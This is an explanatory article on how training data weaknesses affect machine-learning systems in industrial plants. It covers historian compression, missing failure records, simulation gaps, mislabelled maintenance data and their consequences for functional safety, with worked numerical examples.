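# Data weaknesses of machine-learning systems in safety-critical industry, and how the data are managed in operation

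## How learned software differs from programmed software in an industrial plant

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from example data. A developer chooses the form of the program, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters until the outputs fit the examples. Factories, process plants and utilities use such models to spot failing equipment, steer processes and search records. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), written for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, documents real uses of AI. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* reports about 250 cases in the regulator's collection, including maintenance systems and the control of machinery and process plant.

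A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from data, so a wrong, missing or outdated record can make the model unsafe even if all its code is correct. Ordinary control software can also fail because of bad data, so the difference between the two has to be defined carefully.

### Where models sit in a plant

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers commonly sort it by the Purdue Model, a hierarchy that runs from the instruments on the pipework (level 0) to the company's business networks (levels 4 and 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists typical uses of AI at each level.

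Sensors and actuators make up level 0. Their role in machine learning is mostly to supply readings that developers use to train models at higher levels. Level 1 consists of local controllers, small rugged computers that each regulate one machine or line. Some newer controllers run a compact, already trained model that detects anomalies.

A learned model can also control equipment directly. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid in a distillation column steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. A model now does this. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions and keeps those that earn a high numerical reward. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, they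 trained it on a simulator that they had built from plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and entered the accepted ones by hand before the model was given direct control. It ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover and has been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the algorithm, reported that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage, so these figures come from a seller and a satisfied customer. They are good evidence that such control is possible, but tell us little about how often it succeeds.

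Operators monitor and run a whole process through the supervisory systems at Level 2. Most models at this level look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert someone. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, however, Yokogawa (2025) connected several learned controllers for acid gas removal to the plant's production control system, keeping the existing safety functions in place. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas), but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

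The site-wide systems at level 3 include the historian, a database that stores a plant's sensor readings and equipment states over time. Models that predict maintenance needs usually use its data. Years of plant records can also be used for other purposes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* describes tools that Blue Wave AI Labs built from nuclear plant data to help the operator Constellation use reactor fuel more efficiently.

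Large language models appear mostly in the business networks of levels 4 and 5, where they work on documents or on data exported from the plant. The British cases include analysing incidents and writing training material. CISA and its partners advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

### How developers train and test a model

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes the usual procedure for training a model. The developer sets the required performance, chooses an untrained model and a learning algorithm, and assembles the data. The developer then fits the model's parameters to the training data, using validation data to compare settings between rounds of fitting, until the model performs well enough or stops improving. The final check uses test data, which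 must be independent of the training data. Validation data are unsuitable for this check because the developer chose the settings that scored well on them.

In supervised learning, each example carries a label, the answer that the model should give, such as "healthy" or "faulty" for an hour of pump readings. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. Many anomaly detectors are unsupervised. The developer fits them to records of supposedly normal operation, and they raise an alarm when readings depart from that pattern. In the ENEOS case, the system learned from the simulator instead of a fixed dataset, so an error in the simulator would have had much the same effect as an error in training data.

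Suppose a developer tests a fault detector on 10,000 hours of records, of which 100 contain a real fault. The detector raises 120 alarms, and 80 of them are right. It therefore misses 20 faults, a false-negative rate of 20%, and raises 40 false alarms in 9,900 healthy hours, a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are right (80 of 120, or 0.67) and the share of faults caught (0.80), here 0.73. Accuracy is a poor measure here because faults are rare. The detector is right in 99.4% of hours, but a device that never raised an alarm would be right in 99%.

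### Functional safety and integrity levels

How many misses a plant can accept from a model depends on what other protection is in place when the model misses something. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment and control systems working correctly. It is made up of safety functions, each of which brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one particular hazardous event. For example, an automatic valve performs a safety function when it shuts off the inflow to an overfilling tank.

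A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how dependable a safety function must be. The four levels are roughly a factor of ten apart. In many process applications, according to Analog Devices' *Safety Matters*, a SIL 1 function cuts the risk by a factor of 10, SIL 2 by 100, SIL 3 by 1,000 and SIL 4 by 10,000. For a protection system that acts only when needed, the ILO Encyclopaedia gives each level a probability of failure on demand, starting at fewer than one failure in ten demands for SIL 1. Functions that work continuously have targets for failures per hour instead. Engineers can choose the level using a chart like the one in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, based on how bad the harm would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could get out of the way and how likely the event is.

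By this measure, the fault detector above, which misses one fault in five, would fall short of SIL 1. A better detector's reliability would be hard to prove by testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 independent demands without a miss, and no plant has 3,000 overfills on record.

Standards for software rely heavily on how engineers specify, write and review it. They aim to prevent systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake and can be removed only by changing the design, procedures or documents. A worn relay fails at random, but a wrong line of code fails every time the same conditions recur, as does a model fitted to the wrong records.

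The IEC is only now bringing AI into the scope of the basic standard, IEC 61508. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, found that mature safety standards did not deal with AI and that some forbade it. The new edition of IEC 61508's first part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), clarifies the matter. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

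The 2024 technical report also ranks models by how closely they are involved in a safety function. At the highest level, the model is part of the safety system and can make decisions by itself. At lower levels, it only diagnoses, or engineers use it only while developing the system. At the second-lowest level, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the protective equipment has to act. At the lowest level, it is completely isolated from the safety function. The ENEOS controller probably belongs at the second-lowest level because it has no protective duty, but a bad valve setting could make the interlocks act more often.

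### A programmed rule and a learned one

For example, liquid in a tank might enter a vent line once the level passes 2.6 m. The level can rise by 1 cm a minute, and operators need 30 minutes to react, so an engineer specifies an alarm at 2.30 m. A programmer writes code that compares the sensor reading with 2.30, perhaps in ladder logic, a diagram-like language for plant controllers. A reviewer can then check the program against the specification, and a tester can enter 2.29 and 2.31 and check the result.

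If the system instead learns the limit from past records, the requirement becomes "warn when the level is abnormal", and the records determine what counts as abnormal. ISO/IEC describe such functions as less specification-driven and more driven by observation of the data, and list the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the obstacles to verifying them. The developer still writes requirements, but the records now supply part of the specification, and a reviewer who reads only the requirement and the code misses that part. In reinforcement learning, the reward function also supplies some of it. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the ENEOS algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward function the key to the method.

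The simplest learned alarm sets its limit at the mean of past levels plus three standard deviations, so it has only two fitted parameters. Statisticians were setting limits this way long before machine learning. If clean records have a mean of 2.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the limit is 2.0 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.30 m, the same as the engineer's.

Suppose next that 5% of the records come from an overfill that nobody noticed, when the level hovered around 3.0 m with the same deviation. The new limit follows in three steps:

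- The mean rises a little: 0.95 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 3.0 = 2.05 m.
- The variance is the spread within each group plus the spread between them: 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.05 × (3.0 − 2.0)² = 0.0575. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.24 m, more than double the old one.
- The limit becomes 2.05 + 3 × 0.24, or about 2.77 m.

The contaminated data raise the alarm limit mainly by increasing the standard deviation, which the algorithm multiplies by three. If the level rises by 1 cm a minute, the alarm that gave 30 minutes' warning now sounds 17 minutes after liquid has entered the vent line. At 10% contamination, the limit would be about 3.05 m, which is above the average level during the overfill, and most readings in a repeat of the accident would be below the limit.

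### Three marks of a weakness specific to machine learning

A fault that a model learns from its training data remains after the data are deleted. Once the alarm limit has been fitted at 2.77, deleting every overfill record from the historian will not change it; only refitting it on clean records will. CISA and its partners make a similar point about trade secrets, noting that process readings a plant would normally keep only briefly may remain "stored (statistically)" in a model trained on them. Gaps in the training data persist in the same way. According to ISO/IEC, if the training data leave out important cases, the resulting model is incorrect.

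The routine that computed 2.77 m calculated the mean and the deviation correctly, and it would pass any code review or unit test. The plant has a systematic failure in the full sense of the term, but an engineer who looks for a bug in the code will find none. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier et al., 2023) therefore sorts the root causes of AI risk by the stage of a system's life at which they arise. Biased training data arise during data collection and preparation, which a software audit may never cover.

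Learned software can perform worse without being changed, because the plant no longer matches the records the software was built from. Suppose the plant uses the clean limit of 2.30 m and then starts running the tank at 2.2 m. About 16% of normal readings will now exceed the limit, and operators will start ignoring the alarm or somebody will switch it off. Performance does not always fall, though. Yokogawa reported that the ENEOS model stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year, and that it did not need replacing after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown.

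### The objection from conventional data faults

Programmed software can also fail because of its data. Someone might enter 2.77 in a configuration table where the specification has 2.30, and the tank would overfill even though the code is correct. A technician might load the calibration table of a different sensor, and every later reading would be off by a few percent. Performance also falls without any change to the software when a sensor ages or the process changes while a limit stays fixed. Standards writers have long known this. The software part of the new IEC 61508, in the draft that IEC (2025) circulated for voting, has an annex of guidance on systems configured by application data, graded from equipment with fixed functions to equipment with open functions.

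Much of the objection is right. The third mark is only a difference of degree, since any fixed rule can become outdated. A learned rule can become outdated in more ways because it depends on more features of the process. The second mark is also largely a difference of degree, since conventional plants have always had faults outside the code. But data in a conventional plant adjust behaviour that someone has written down, whereas data in a learned system supply most of the behaviour. The amount of data also differs, as a configuration table may have hundreds of entries and a neural network can have millions of parameters.

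A reviewer can check each entry in a configuration table individually, which is not possible for the parameters of a neural network. Each table entry has its own meaning and a source outside the table, such as a drawing, a datasheet or a calibration certificate. The reviewer can compare the entry with its source, and correcting a wrong entry removes the fault. A neural network parameter has no such source, and a reviewer can judge whether it is too high or too low only by testing the whole model. One bad batch of records may also have shifted thousands of parameters slightly, leaving no single entry to correct.

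The tank alarm falls on the conventional side of that line, even though it is learned. It is a single number in metres, and anyone who knows about the vent line can see that 2.77 is absurd. The boundary therefore does not exactly separate AI from other software. ISO/IEC draw it in a similar place. They say a model can be transparent and reasonably complete where engineers understand the physical relationship behind a function, but compliance with safety requirements is hard to demonstrate where no scientific account of the process exists. The draft scope of the new IEC 61508, as BSI posted it for comment, similarly covers one class of AI software outright and a second class only with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

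Plants that use opaque models already constrain them with rules that people can check. At Yokkaichi, the engineers confined the model within rule-based limits and left the existing alarms and interlocks active, and operators can switch the model off. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier", Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told Control Global's readers. In the tank, a float switch at 2.5 m would provide a similar safeguard, however the records had affected the learned alarm.

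## What sensor records and plant histories leave out

Most training tables for industrial models start as a query to the historian, the database that stores a plant's signals over time. Each row is a moment and each column is one signal, identified by its tag. The entries are not raw measurements, because instruments, controllers and storage software have already discarded some readings and altered others.

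### From the sensor to the training table

In a reactor that a controller holds at about 80 °C, for example, the first error in the temperature record comes from the thermometer itself. *Exception, Compression, and their Impacts on PI System Performance* (2023), by Brent Bregenzer, an engineer at AVEVA, which makes the PI historian, reproduces a calibration schedule for such instruments. It allows an error of 1 °C on the most critical duties, with a check every 12 months, and 2 °C on less critical ones, with a check every three years. A constant offset does little harm, because the offset is the same in the model's training data and in use. But when a technician corrects it, every later reading shifts by, say, 0.8 °C, and the training data then contain a step that never took place in the reactor. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide to preparing process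 data, adds that the calibration itself may suit past operating conditions that no longer apply.

The control system reads the thermometer at fixed intervals, so faster changes disappear from the record or appear distorted. If it takes a reading every 10 seconds, a ripple that repeats every 12 seconds appears to repeat every 60, because each reading catches the ripple a sixth of a cycle earlier. Data historians probably sample no faster than once a second, according to a Control Global column on real-time data, so an ordinary plant history cannot show the vibration of a shaft that turns 50 times a second. Siang and colleagues warn that a tag can also be a calculated value that the control system has already filtered or clipped, rather than a raw reading.

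The readings then pass through two filters that save storage and network capacity. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* describes the first, a deadband. The program that feeds the historian compares each new reading with the last one it sent and ignores it if the difference is small enough. GE's *The Compression Section* notes that the same setting can produce a band twice as wide on some servers as on others, because some apply the whole deadband on each side of the last value.

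The second filter is swinging-door compression, which AVEVA's *Compression testing* explains step by step:

- From the last stored point, the software draws two lines, the "doors", to points just above and just below the latest reading. The compression deviation sets how far above and below.
- When a new reading arrives, the software checks whether a line from the stored point to the new reading runs between the doors. If it does, the software discards the previous reading and redraws the doors, which may only narrow.
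- If the line falls outside, the software stores the previous reading and starts again from there.

Anyone who later requests the values between two stored points gets a straight line. This line is accurate for some signals, such as the level of a tank that fills steadily for eight hours, for which the record may contain only two points.

An export usually combines records from several systems, whose clocks may differ. If the clock in the cooling valve's controller runs 20 seconds fast, the export can show the temperature falling before the valve opened. A model may learn this false order, and its predictions will get worse when someone corrects the clock.

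Units cause similar breaks. When a plant switches a tag from Fahrenheit to Celsius, 176 becomes 80, and a table that ignores the switch shows a false drop in temperature. Units can also affect how much detail the historian keeps. Bregenzer's table of example settings gives Fahrenheit tags a compression deviation of 0.5 degrees and Celsius tags 1 degree. Since 0.5 °F is only 0.28 °C, the same thermometer's record would be much coarser in Celsius.

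Missing values are the last problem and the easiest to hide. According to GE's *Notes on Collector and Archive Compression*, the historian collects only the first of a series of readings flagged "bad quality". A six-hour sensor failure may therefore leave a single bad entry, just as a one-minute failure may. If the export routine drops that entry and interpolates, the failure appears as a smooth line, calculated partly from the first good reading after the gap. A model running live would not yet have that reading. Siang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which the plant updates a laboratory result weekly but an analyst retrieves it hourly, so the table has 168 rows for one measurement.

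### How compression can erase a warning

Suppose the reactor's cooling valve starts to stick. It stays still while the temperature error builds up, then jumps too far, so the temperature, which used to sit at 80.2 °C, now swings between 80.0 and 80.4 °C every four minutes. A week later the valve jams and the reactor overheats. The historian uses Bregenzer's example settings for a non-critical Celsius tag: a reading every 10 seconds, a deadband of 0.5 °C and a compression deviation of 1 °C. Timers also force a value through the deadband filter every 10 minutes and through the compression filter every eight hours.

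- In eight hours the thermometer gives 2,880 readings, which cover 120 swings.
- No two readings differ by more than 0.4 °C, so none leaves the deadband. Only the 10-minute timer lets values through, about 48 of them.
- Those values also differ by at most 0.4 °C, too little to fall outside the doors. The eight-hour timer stores one.
- The export routine draws a line from this value to the one stored eight hours earlier and fills 2,880 rows along it.

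The swings are missing from this table, so the week before the failure looks like any other. A model trained on the table cannot learn that the swings are a warning, even if it later runs on live readings that contain them.

Bregenzer's rule is to keep the compression deviation at or below the instrument's precision, which engineers look up in calibration documents. But a calibration tolerance limits how far the reading may be from the true temperature, and a thermometer that reads 1 °C low still shows a swing of 0.4 °C. How closely the instrument repeats its own readings would be a better guide. Careful settings can work. In a refinery study that Bregenzer describes, filtering cut one pressure tag from about 3.2 million stored values to 146,000, and the reconstructed pressure stayed within 0.022 psi of the original.

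Many archives are much coarser. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, examined 21 tags from a Celanese plant in Canada. For the worst tag, the historian had kept about one value in 94, and only five tags had a compression factor (original values divided by stored ones) of 3 or less. They also compressed three intact flow records from BP. The average shifted slightly, the variance fell, and two signals that had passed a test for linear behaviour failed it at a factor of 4. They advise against analysing data with a factor above 3, whereas Bregenzer's presentation gives 3:1 as the suggested *minimum*. Bregenzer wants fast queries and displays, while Thornhill and colleagues want data fit for fault detection, but a plant has only one archive for both uses.

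Storage has become cheaper since 2004, and Siang and colleagues report that many sites have switched compression off, although it may still affect data from older years in the same archive. Some companies, however, are reducing how much they store. An offshore driller in Bregenzer's presentation sends its data by satellite. It had no filtering on most tags, and in a pilot it cut the number of values it stored by about 94%.

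Even where compression loses no warning, the lower variance can cause false alarms. If compression halved the variance of the clean records behind the learned tank alarm described earlier, the standard deviation would fall from 0.1 to 0.071 m and the alarm limit from 2.30 to 2.21 m. Live readings would keep their full spread, so about 1.7% of normal readings would set off the alarm, compared with 0.1% before.

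In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) tested artificial signals of 1,000 points at Saudi Aramco. Compression reduced a temperature signal to 32 points and a vibration signal to 331. They report that overly aggressive compression hid 35% of brief anomalies, but say little about how they counted. Compression also made some models look better. The mean absolute error of a linear regression forecasting temperature was 0.20 with the raw data and 0.04 with the compressed data. The straight lines in compressed data are easy to forecast, so the improvement probably has more to do with the storage software than with the process.

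An engineer who receives only the exported table can still check for this. Along a straight line, the change from one row to the next is constant, so the second difference (the change in that change) is zero. Thornhill and colleagues count these zeros to estimate the compression factor. If a table has 10 rows and 6 zero second differences, about 4 values are real and the compression factor is 10/4, or 2.5. The table must have the original sampling interval, or the estimate will be too low.

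### Long records of few conditions

Plants have plenty of samples. *Managing AI in Manufacturing Systems*, by Youssef, Pfrommer and colleagues, suggests at least 50,000 for a small model on a complex time-series task, and a sensor tag recorded every 10 seconds produces that many in six days. But the paper also calls for diverse data, and even six years of steady running may contain very little diversity.

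Controllers are one reason sensor records can leave out how a process responds. When more heat enters the reactor, the controller opens the cooling valve and the temperature barely moves. The record then shows large valve movements alongside a nearly constant temperature. A model fitted to it may show that cooling has no effect, or even an effect with the wrong sign, since the valve opens furthest when the reactor is slightly too hot. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a similar problem at a sugar mill, where the data engineers collected with the original controllers running were poorly suited to fitting a model that was accurate at the frequencies most important for the new control design. Better data would have required disturbing the process on purpose, which would have worsened control during the experiment.

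Maintenance also keeps failures out of the records. Suppose a plant has 50 pumps and replaces every bearing after 18 months, when most would have lasted three years. In 20 years it collects the histories of more than 600 bearings, hardly any of which wore out, and nobody knows how long the others would have lasted. A model whose warnings prompt early replacement also reduces the number of failures recorded.

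Dangerous states are rarer still, because interlocks and operators usually stop the process before it reaches them. Data cleaning can then delete the few examples that exist. Siang and colleagues recommend discarding points outside the normal operating range. That is reasonable for their main example, a model that estimates product quality from other measurements, but a fault detector may need those points. They also warn that a simple filter for removing shutdowns can remove process upsets too.

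Laboratories can stage only the faults that somebody thinks of. For *FactoryNet*, Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) recorded two industrial robot arms with 27 kinds of deliberate fault. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. On recordings from a different session, detectors scored between 0.64 and 1.00 on fault types that were in their training data. On new types, the scores in one set of recordings were between 0.41 and 0.53. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise particular faults but not faults in general.

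### Confident answers outside the training data

A model need not become less certain when it meets something new. Suppose a classifier judges from the outlet temperature T whether a heater is clean or fouled. In the training records, fouled heaters run near 60 °C, clean ones near 80 °C, and none above 85 °C. A logistic model, one of the simplest classifiers, might fit this formula:

P(clean) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (T − 70)))

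At 70 °C the probability of "clean" is 0.5, and at 80 °C it is 0.993. If the heater overheats to 120 °C, the probability is only about one part in 70 billion below 1, even though no training record resembles that state. The formula measures distance from the boundary at 70 °C and does not account for whether there were any data nearby. The probabilities of "clean" and "fouled" must also add up to 1, so the model cannot output "neither".

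More complex models have related problems. Many neural networks consist of piecewise-linear units, so their scores also tend to keep growing linearly far from the training data. A decision tree repeats the answer it gives at the edge of the data, with the same confidence.

An engineer can put a range check or an anomaly detector in front of the classifier. Either would catch a reading of 120 °C, but both can miss other abnormal data. A range check can accept a temperature of 80 °C and a flow of zero because each is within its range, although the two have never occurred together. Siang and colleagues point out that three-standard-deviation limits may fail when a process has several operating modes. If an air flow spends half its time at 100 units and half at 200, the mean is 150 and the standard deviation is 50, so the limits are 0 and 300. A reading of 150 then counts as normal, although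 the plant never produces it in normal running.

### What a failure-free record can support

If a model has run for a long time without a dangerous failure, how low can its owner say the failure rate is? Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

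Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of the rate itself. If the rate were higher than 3/n, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

For a system that runs continuously, the calculation uses hours instead of trials. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), and the upper bound on λ is about 3/T. Supporting a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years for one installation, or almost three and a half years for 100 installations. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

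Counting readings instead of hours does not make the evidence stronger. A plant that takes a reading every 10 seconds collects three million in 347 days, but that is only about 8,300 hours, so the bound is 3/8,300, or roughly 360 failures per million hours. Three million correct answers in a row would support an error rate of one per million *readings* only if the readings were independent. They are not, because the reactor at 10:00:10 is almost the same as at 10:00:00, so a model that is right about one reading will nearly always be right about the next. As a rough guide, if each value has a correlation of 0.99 with the one before and the correlation fades steadily, three million readings estimate an average about as well as 15,000 independent ones. Interpolated tables contain even less independent information. In the reactor example, 2,880 rows came from two stored values.

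Even operating hours are not fully independent. A month of steady running on one feedstock may be close to a single trial, and 100 pumps that use the same machine-learning model share the same gap in its training data. The bound also applies only to the conditions in which the hours accumulated, so three million hours of steady operation provide little evidence about start-up.

### Simulated and synthetic data

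Simulation seems the obvious way to fill these gaps. Engineers can overheat a simulated reactor without endangering anyone and repeat a rare fault thousands of times. The program can label each fault automatically because it inserted the fault itself. In visual inspection, software can render artificial defects, or an image generator can add them to pictures of sound parts. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* reports a strong result of this kind.

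In that 2026 paper, detectors for surface defects on an industrial grip and a glossy toy car performed poorly when trained on few real images. Adding rendered images fixed this. Detectors trained on rendered images and half the labelled real images did better than those trained on the full real set alone.

Simulators leave things out too. Simulated data are typically clean and often lack the noise, variability and rare events of real data, according to *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026). *Physical AI* (2026) describes four gaps between simulation and reality. In a dynamics gap, the simulated physics is wrong. In an observation gap, the simulated sensors differ from the real ones in their timing or errors. In a distribution gap, the simulation does not cover the situations the machine will meet. In an objective gap, the simulation counts the wrong thing as success, for instance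 when a part reaches the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture. Each gap needs a different remedy. For example, better physics will not close the observation gap when simulated readings arrive every 10 seconds but the real ones have passed through a deadband.

Recent experiments have measured the gap. In *SynSur*, Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator using 100 pictures of pitting, small craters in the steel of ball screws. They used it to add 1,000 defects to clean images, kept the best 420 and trained three detectors, then repeated the process with scratches on phone screens. All tests used real images. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the defects, avoids false detections and places the box accurately.

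| Defect and detector | Real images only | Synthetic only | Both (best of four settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitting, YOLOv26 | 0.652 | 0.393 | 0.667 |
| Pitting, YOLOX | 0.595 | 0.294 | 0.606 |
| Pitting, LW-DETR | 0.666 | 0.456 | 0.663 |
| Scratches, YOLOv26 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.934 |

Synthetic images alone were a poor substitute for real ones in every row. Adding them to the full real set changed the results little, and the small gains in the first two rows may come partly from picking the best of four settings on the same test images. *A Synthetic Data Pipeline for Supporting Manufacturing SMEs in Visual Assembly Control* (2025) found a similar drop in a small assembly-inspection task. On a related 0-to-1 measure, two models trained only on synthetic images scored 0.206 and 0.226 lower on real images than on synthetic ones.

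Fault detectors trained on simulated data can fail completely on real machines. Petersen and colleagues trained detectors on simulations of five robot arms. On the two real arms, these detectors scored between 0.44 and 0.58, no better than guessing, while detectors trained on real runs from the same session scored 0.85 to 0.90. The simulated data was much more useful for learning the normal work cycle. Models trained on it identified the stage of a pick-and-place task with 76% and 67% of the accuracy of models trained on real data.

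The team then tuned the simulator to one fault on one arm, a box that weighed 1.2 kg instead of 0.6 kg. A detector trained on the tuned simulation scored 0.91 to 0.98 at finding the fault in the real motor current. It scored 0.76 to 0.79 using the error in joint position, and only after the simulator also copied the irregular timing of the real data logger. But the result did not carry over to the other arm, and the tuning used real recordings of the same fault, which do not exist for a fault that has never happened.

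Simulated tests can also be too easy. Petersen and colleagues discarded 5,138 simulated faults because they left no measurable trace. This kept meaningless labels out of the dataset, but they acknowledge that it also biased the data towards faults that are easy to detect. The ENEOS controller, which also learned on a simulator, probably had a simpler task because it works close to normal operation.

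A computer could simulate three million hours of plant operation in far less than the 342 years they would take in a real plant. The rule of three would then give a bound on failures in the simulator. To apply that bound to the real plant, engineers would have to show that the simulator reproduces the dangerous conditions correctly. That requires real measurements of those conditions, which plant histories lack.

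## Wrong labels and abnormal records in training data

To learn to detect a fault, a supervised model needs data that contain the fault and labels that mark when the machine was faulty. Plants seldom record these labels on purpose, so developers derive them from documents that people wrote for other reasons, such as ordering a part, clearing an alarm or answering a complaint.

### Where industrial labels come from

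Maintenance orders are a common source of wrong labels. *Filtering Misleading Repair Log Labels to Improve Predictive Maintenance Models* (del Moral, Nowaczyk and Pashami) uses two years of data from 67 hospital sterilisers. The repair log showed only when a technician had replaced a component, so the paper labels the last 75 operating cycles before each replacement (about 15 days) "alarm" and the 75 cycles before those "safe". These labels are right only if the component was failing and the sensor data showed it. The technician may have replaced a sound part as a precaution, or misdiagnosed the fault. Hospital staff or another service company may also have made repairs that were never logged.

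The category on a maintenance work order can be misleading. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) examined 16,316 work orders from a fleet of 280 turbines, all filed as corrective or predictive maintenance. Some described inspections, resets, routine servicing or upgrades, so a developer who counted every "corrective" order as a failure would train a model on some inspections labelled as failures.

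Developers then have to turn each event into a period of time, the event window. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026), which covers 72 machines in nine plants, labelled an example positive if a confirmed fault followed within 7, 14 or 30 days. A wrong date shifts the whole window. If a pump fails on 1 March but the technician closes the order on 8 March, and the export keeps only the closing date, a seven-day window marks 1 to 8 March as "about to fail", although the pump was already broken or back in service. The week before the failure is labelled healthy. With one row an hour, this one date produces 336 wrong labels.

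Alarm logs have more exact times, but an alarm shows only that a reading crossed a limit. A model trained on alarms learns to predict alarms, including false ones, and treats a fault that triggered no alarm as normal operation. Security records have a similar weakness. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), developers commonly label network traffic by the time of an attack and the addresses of the attacker and victim, a method that often gives wrong labels.

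Fault labels based on customer complaints miss faults that customers don't notice. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 93 substations, which transfer heat from a district network to buildings. Its 73 faults come from reports of problems such as missing heat, so a fault that only wastes energy may have no label. Such faults may be common. An earlier study cited in the paper found a low temperature difference, a sign of poor efficiency, in 70% of the Swedish substations it analysed. Complaints also don't show when a fault began, so Roelofs and colleagues marked a possible onset where they could see one in the data. They describe their fault categories as expert estimates rather than ground truth.

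Inspectors label products and structures by eye. They can miss up to 25% of certain defect types, according to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025). In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), several non-experts independently labelled pictures of damaged structures. They disagreed mainly about whether a defect was there, and much less about its outline.

### Random and systematic errors

How much harm wrong labels do depends on which labels are wrong as well as on how many. In the mildest case, every label has the same chance η of being wrong, whatever the example. A model with a true error rate R then disagrees with a label either because the model is wrong and the label right, or the other way round:

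measured error = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R

As long as η is below one half, the model with the lower true error also has the lower measured error. With 10% of labels wrong, true error rates of 5% and 12% appear as 14% and 19.6%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that a developer can therefore still pick the model that disagrees least with the labels. This takes more data, because the measured gap between the two models is only 0.8 times the true gap. The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 1.6 times as many. With 40% of labels wrong, the developer would need 25 times as many.

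Systematic errors fall on one kind of example. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pump records, 200 of them faulty. In one version of the labels, 10% are wrong at random. In another, technicians have booked every seal leak as routine servicing, so all the leaks count as healthy. Both versions contain 100 wrong labels. A simple model that gives each condition its most common label would produce these results:

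| True condition | Records | Labelled faulty (random errors) | Model's alarms | Labelled faulty (systematic errors) | Model's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 800 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bearing wear | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seal leak | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Correct labels outnumber the random errors in every row, so the model gets all 1,000 records right. With systematic errors, correct labels are not in the majority for seal leaks. The model therefore misses all the seal leaks, which are half of all faults, and more data of the same kind would not help.

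Test labels usually come from the same work orders, so they contain the same errors and testing does not reveal them. The perfect model seems to miss 80 of 260 labelled faults when it is scored against the random version, a false-negative rate of 31%. The model that misses every leak has a false-negative rate of zero when it is scored against the systematic version. If a developer then built a model that caught the leaks, half of its alarms would count as false and the developer would probably reject it.

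Small shares of wrong labels had little effect in experiments on images. In *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), adding 5% random label errors to the training data of a defect detector lowered its average precision by only 0.006. *ISP-AD* (2025) reports no significant effect when an estimated 2% to 5% of the labels in a set of production images were wrong. But *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) reports that an error rate of 20% can lower test accuracy by up to about 20% when the errors tend to turn one class into another particular class.

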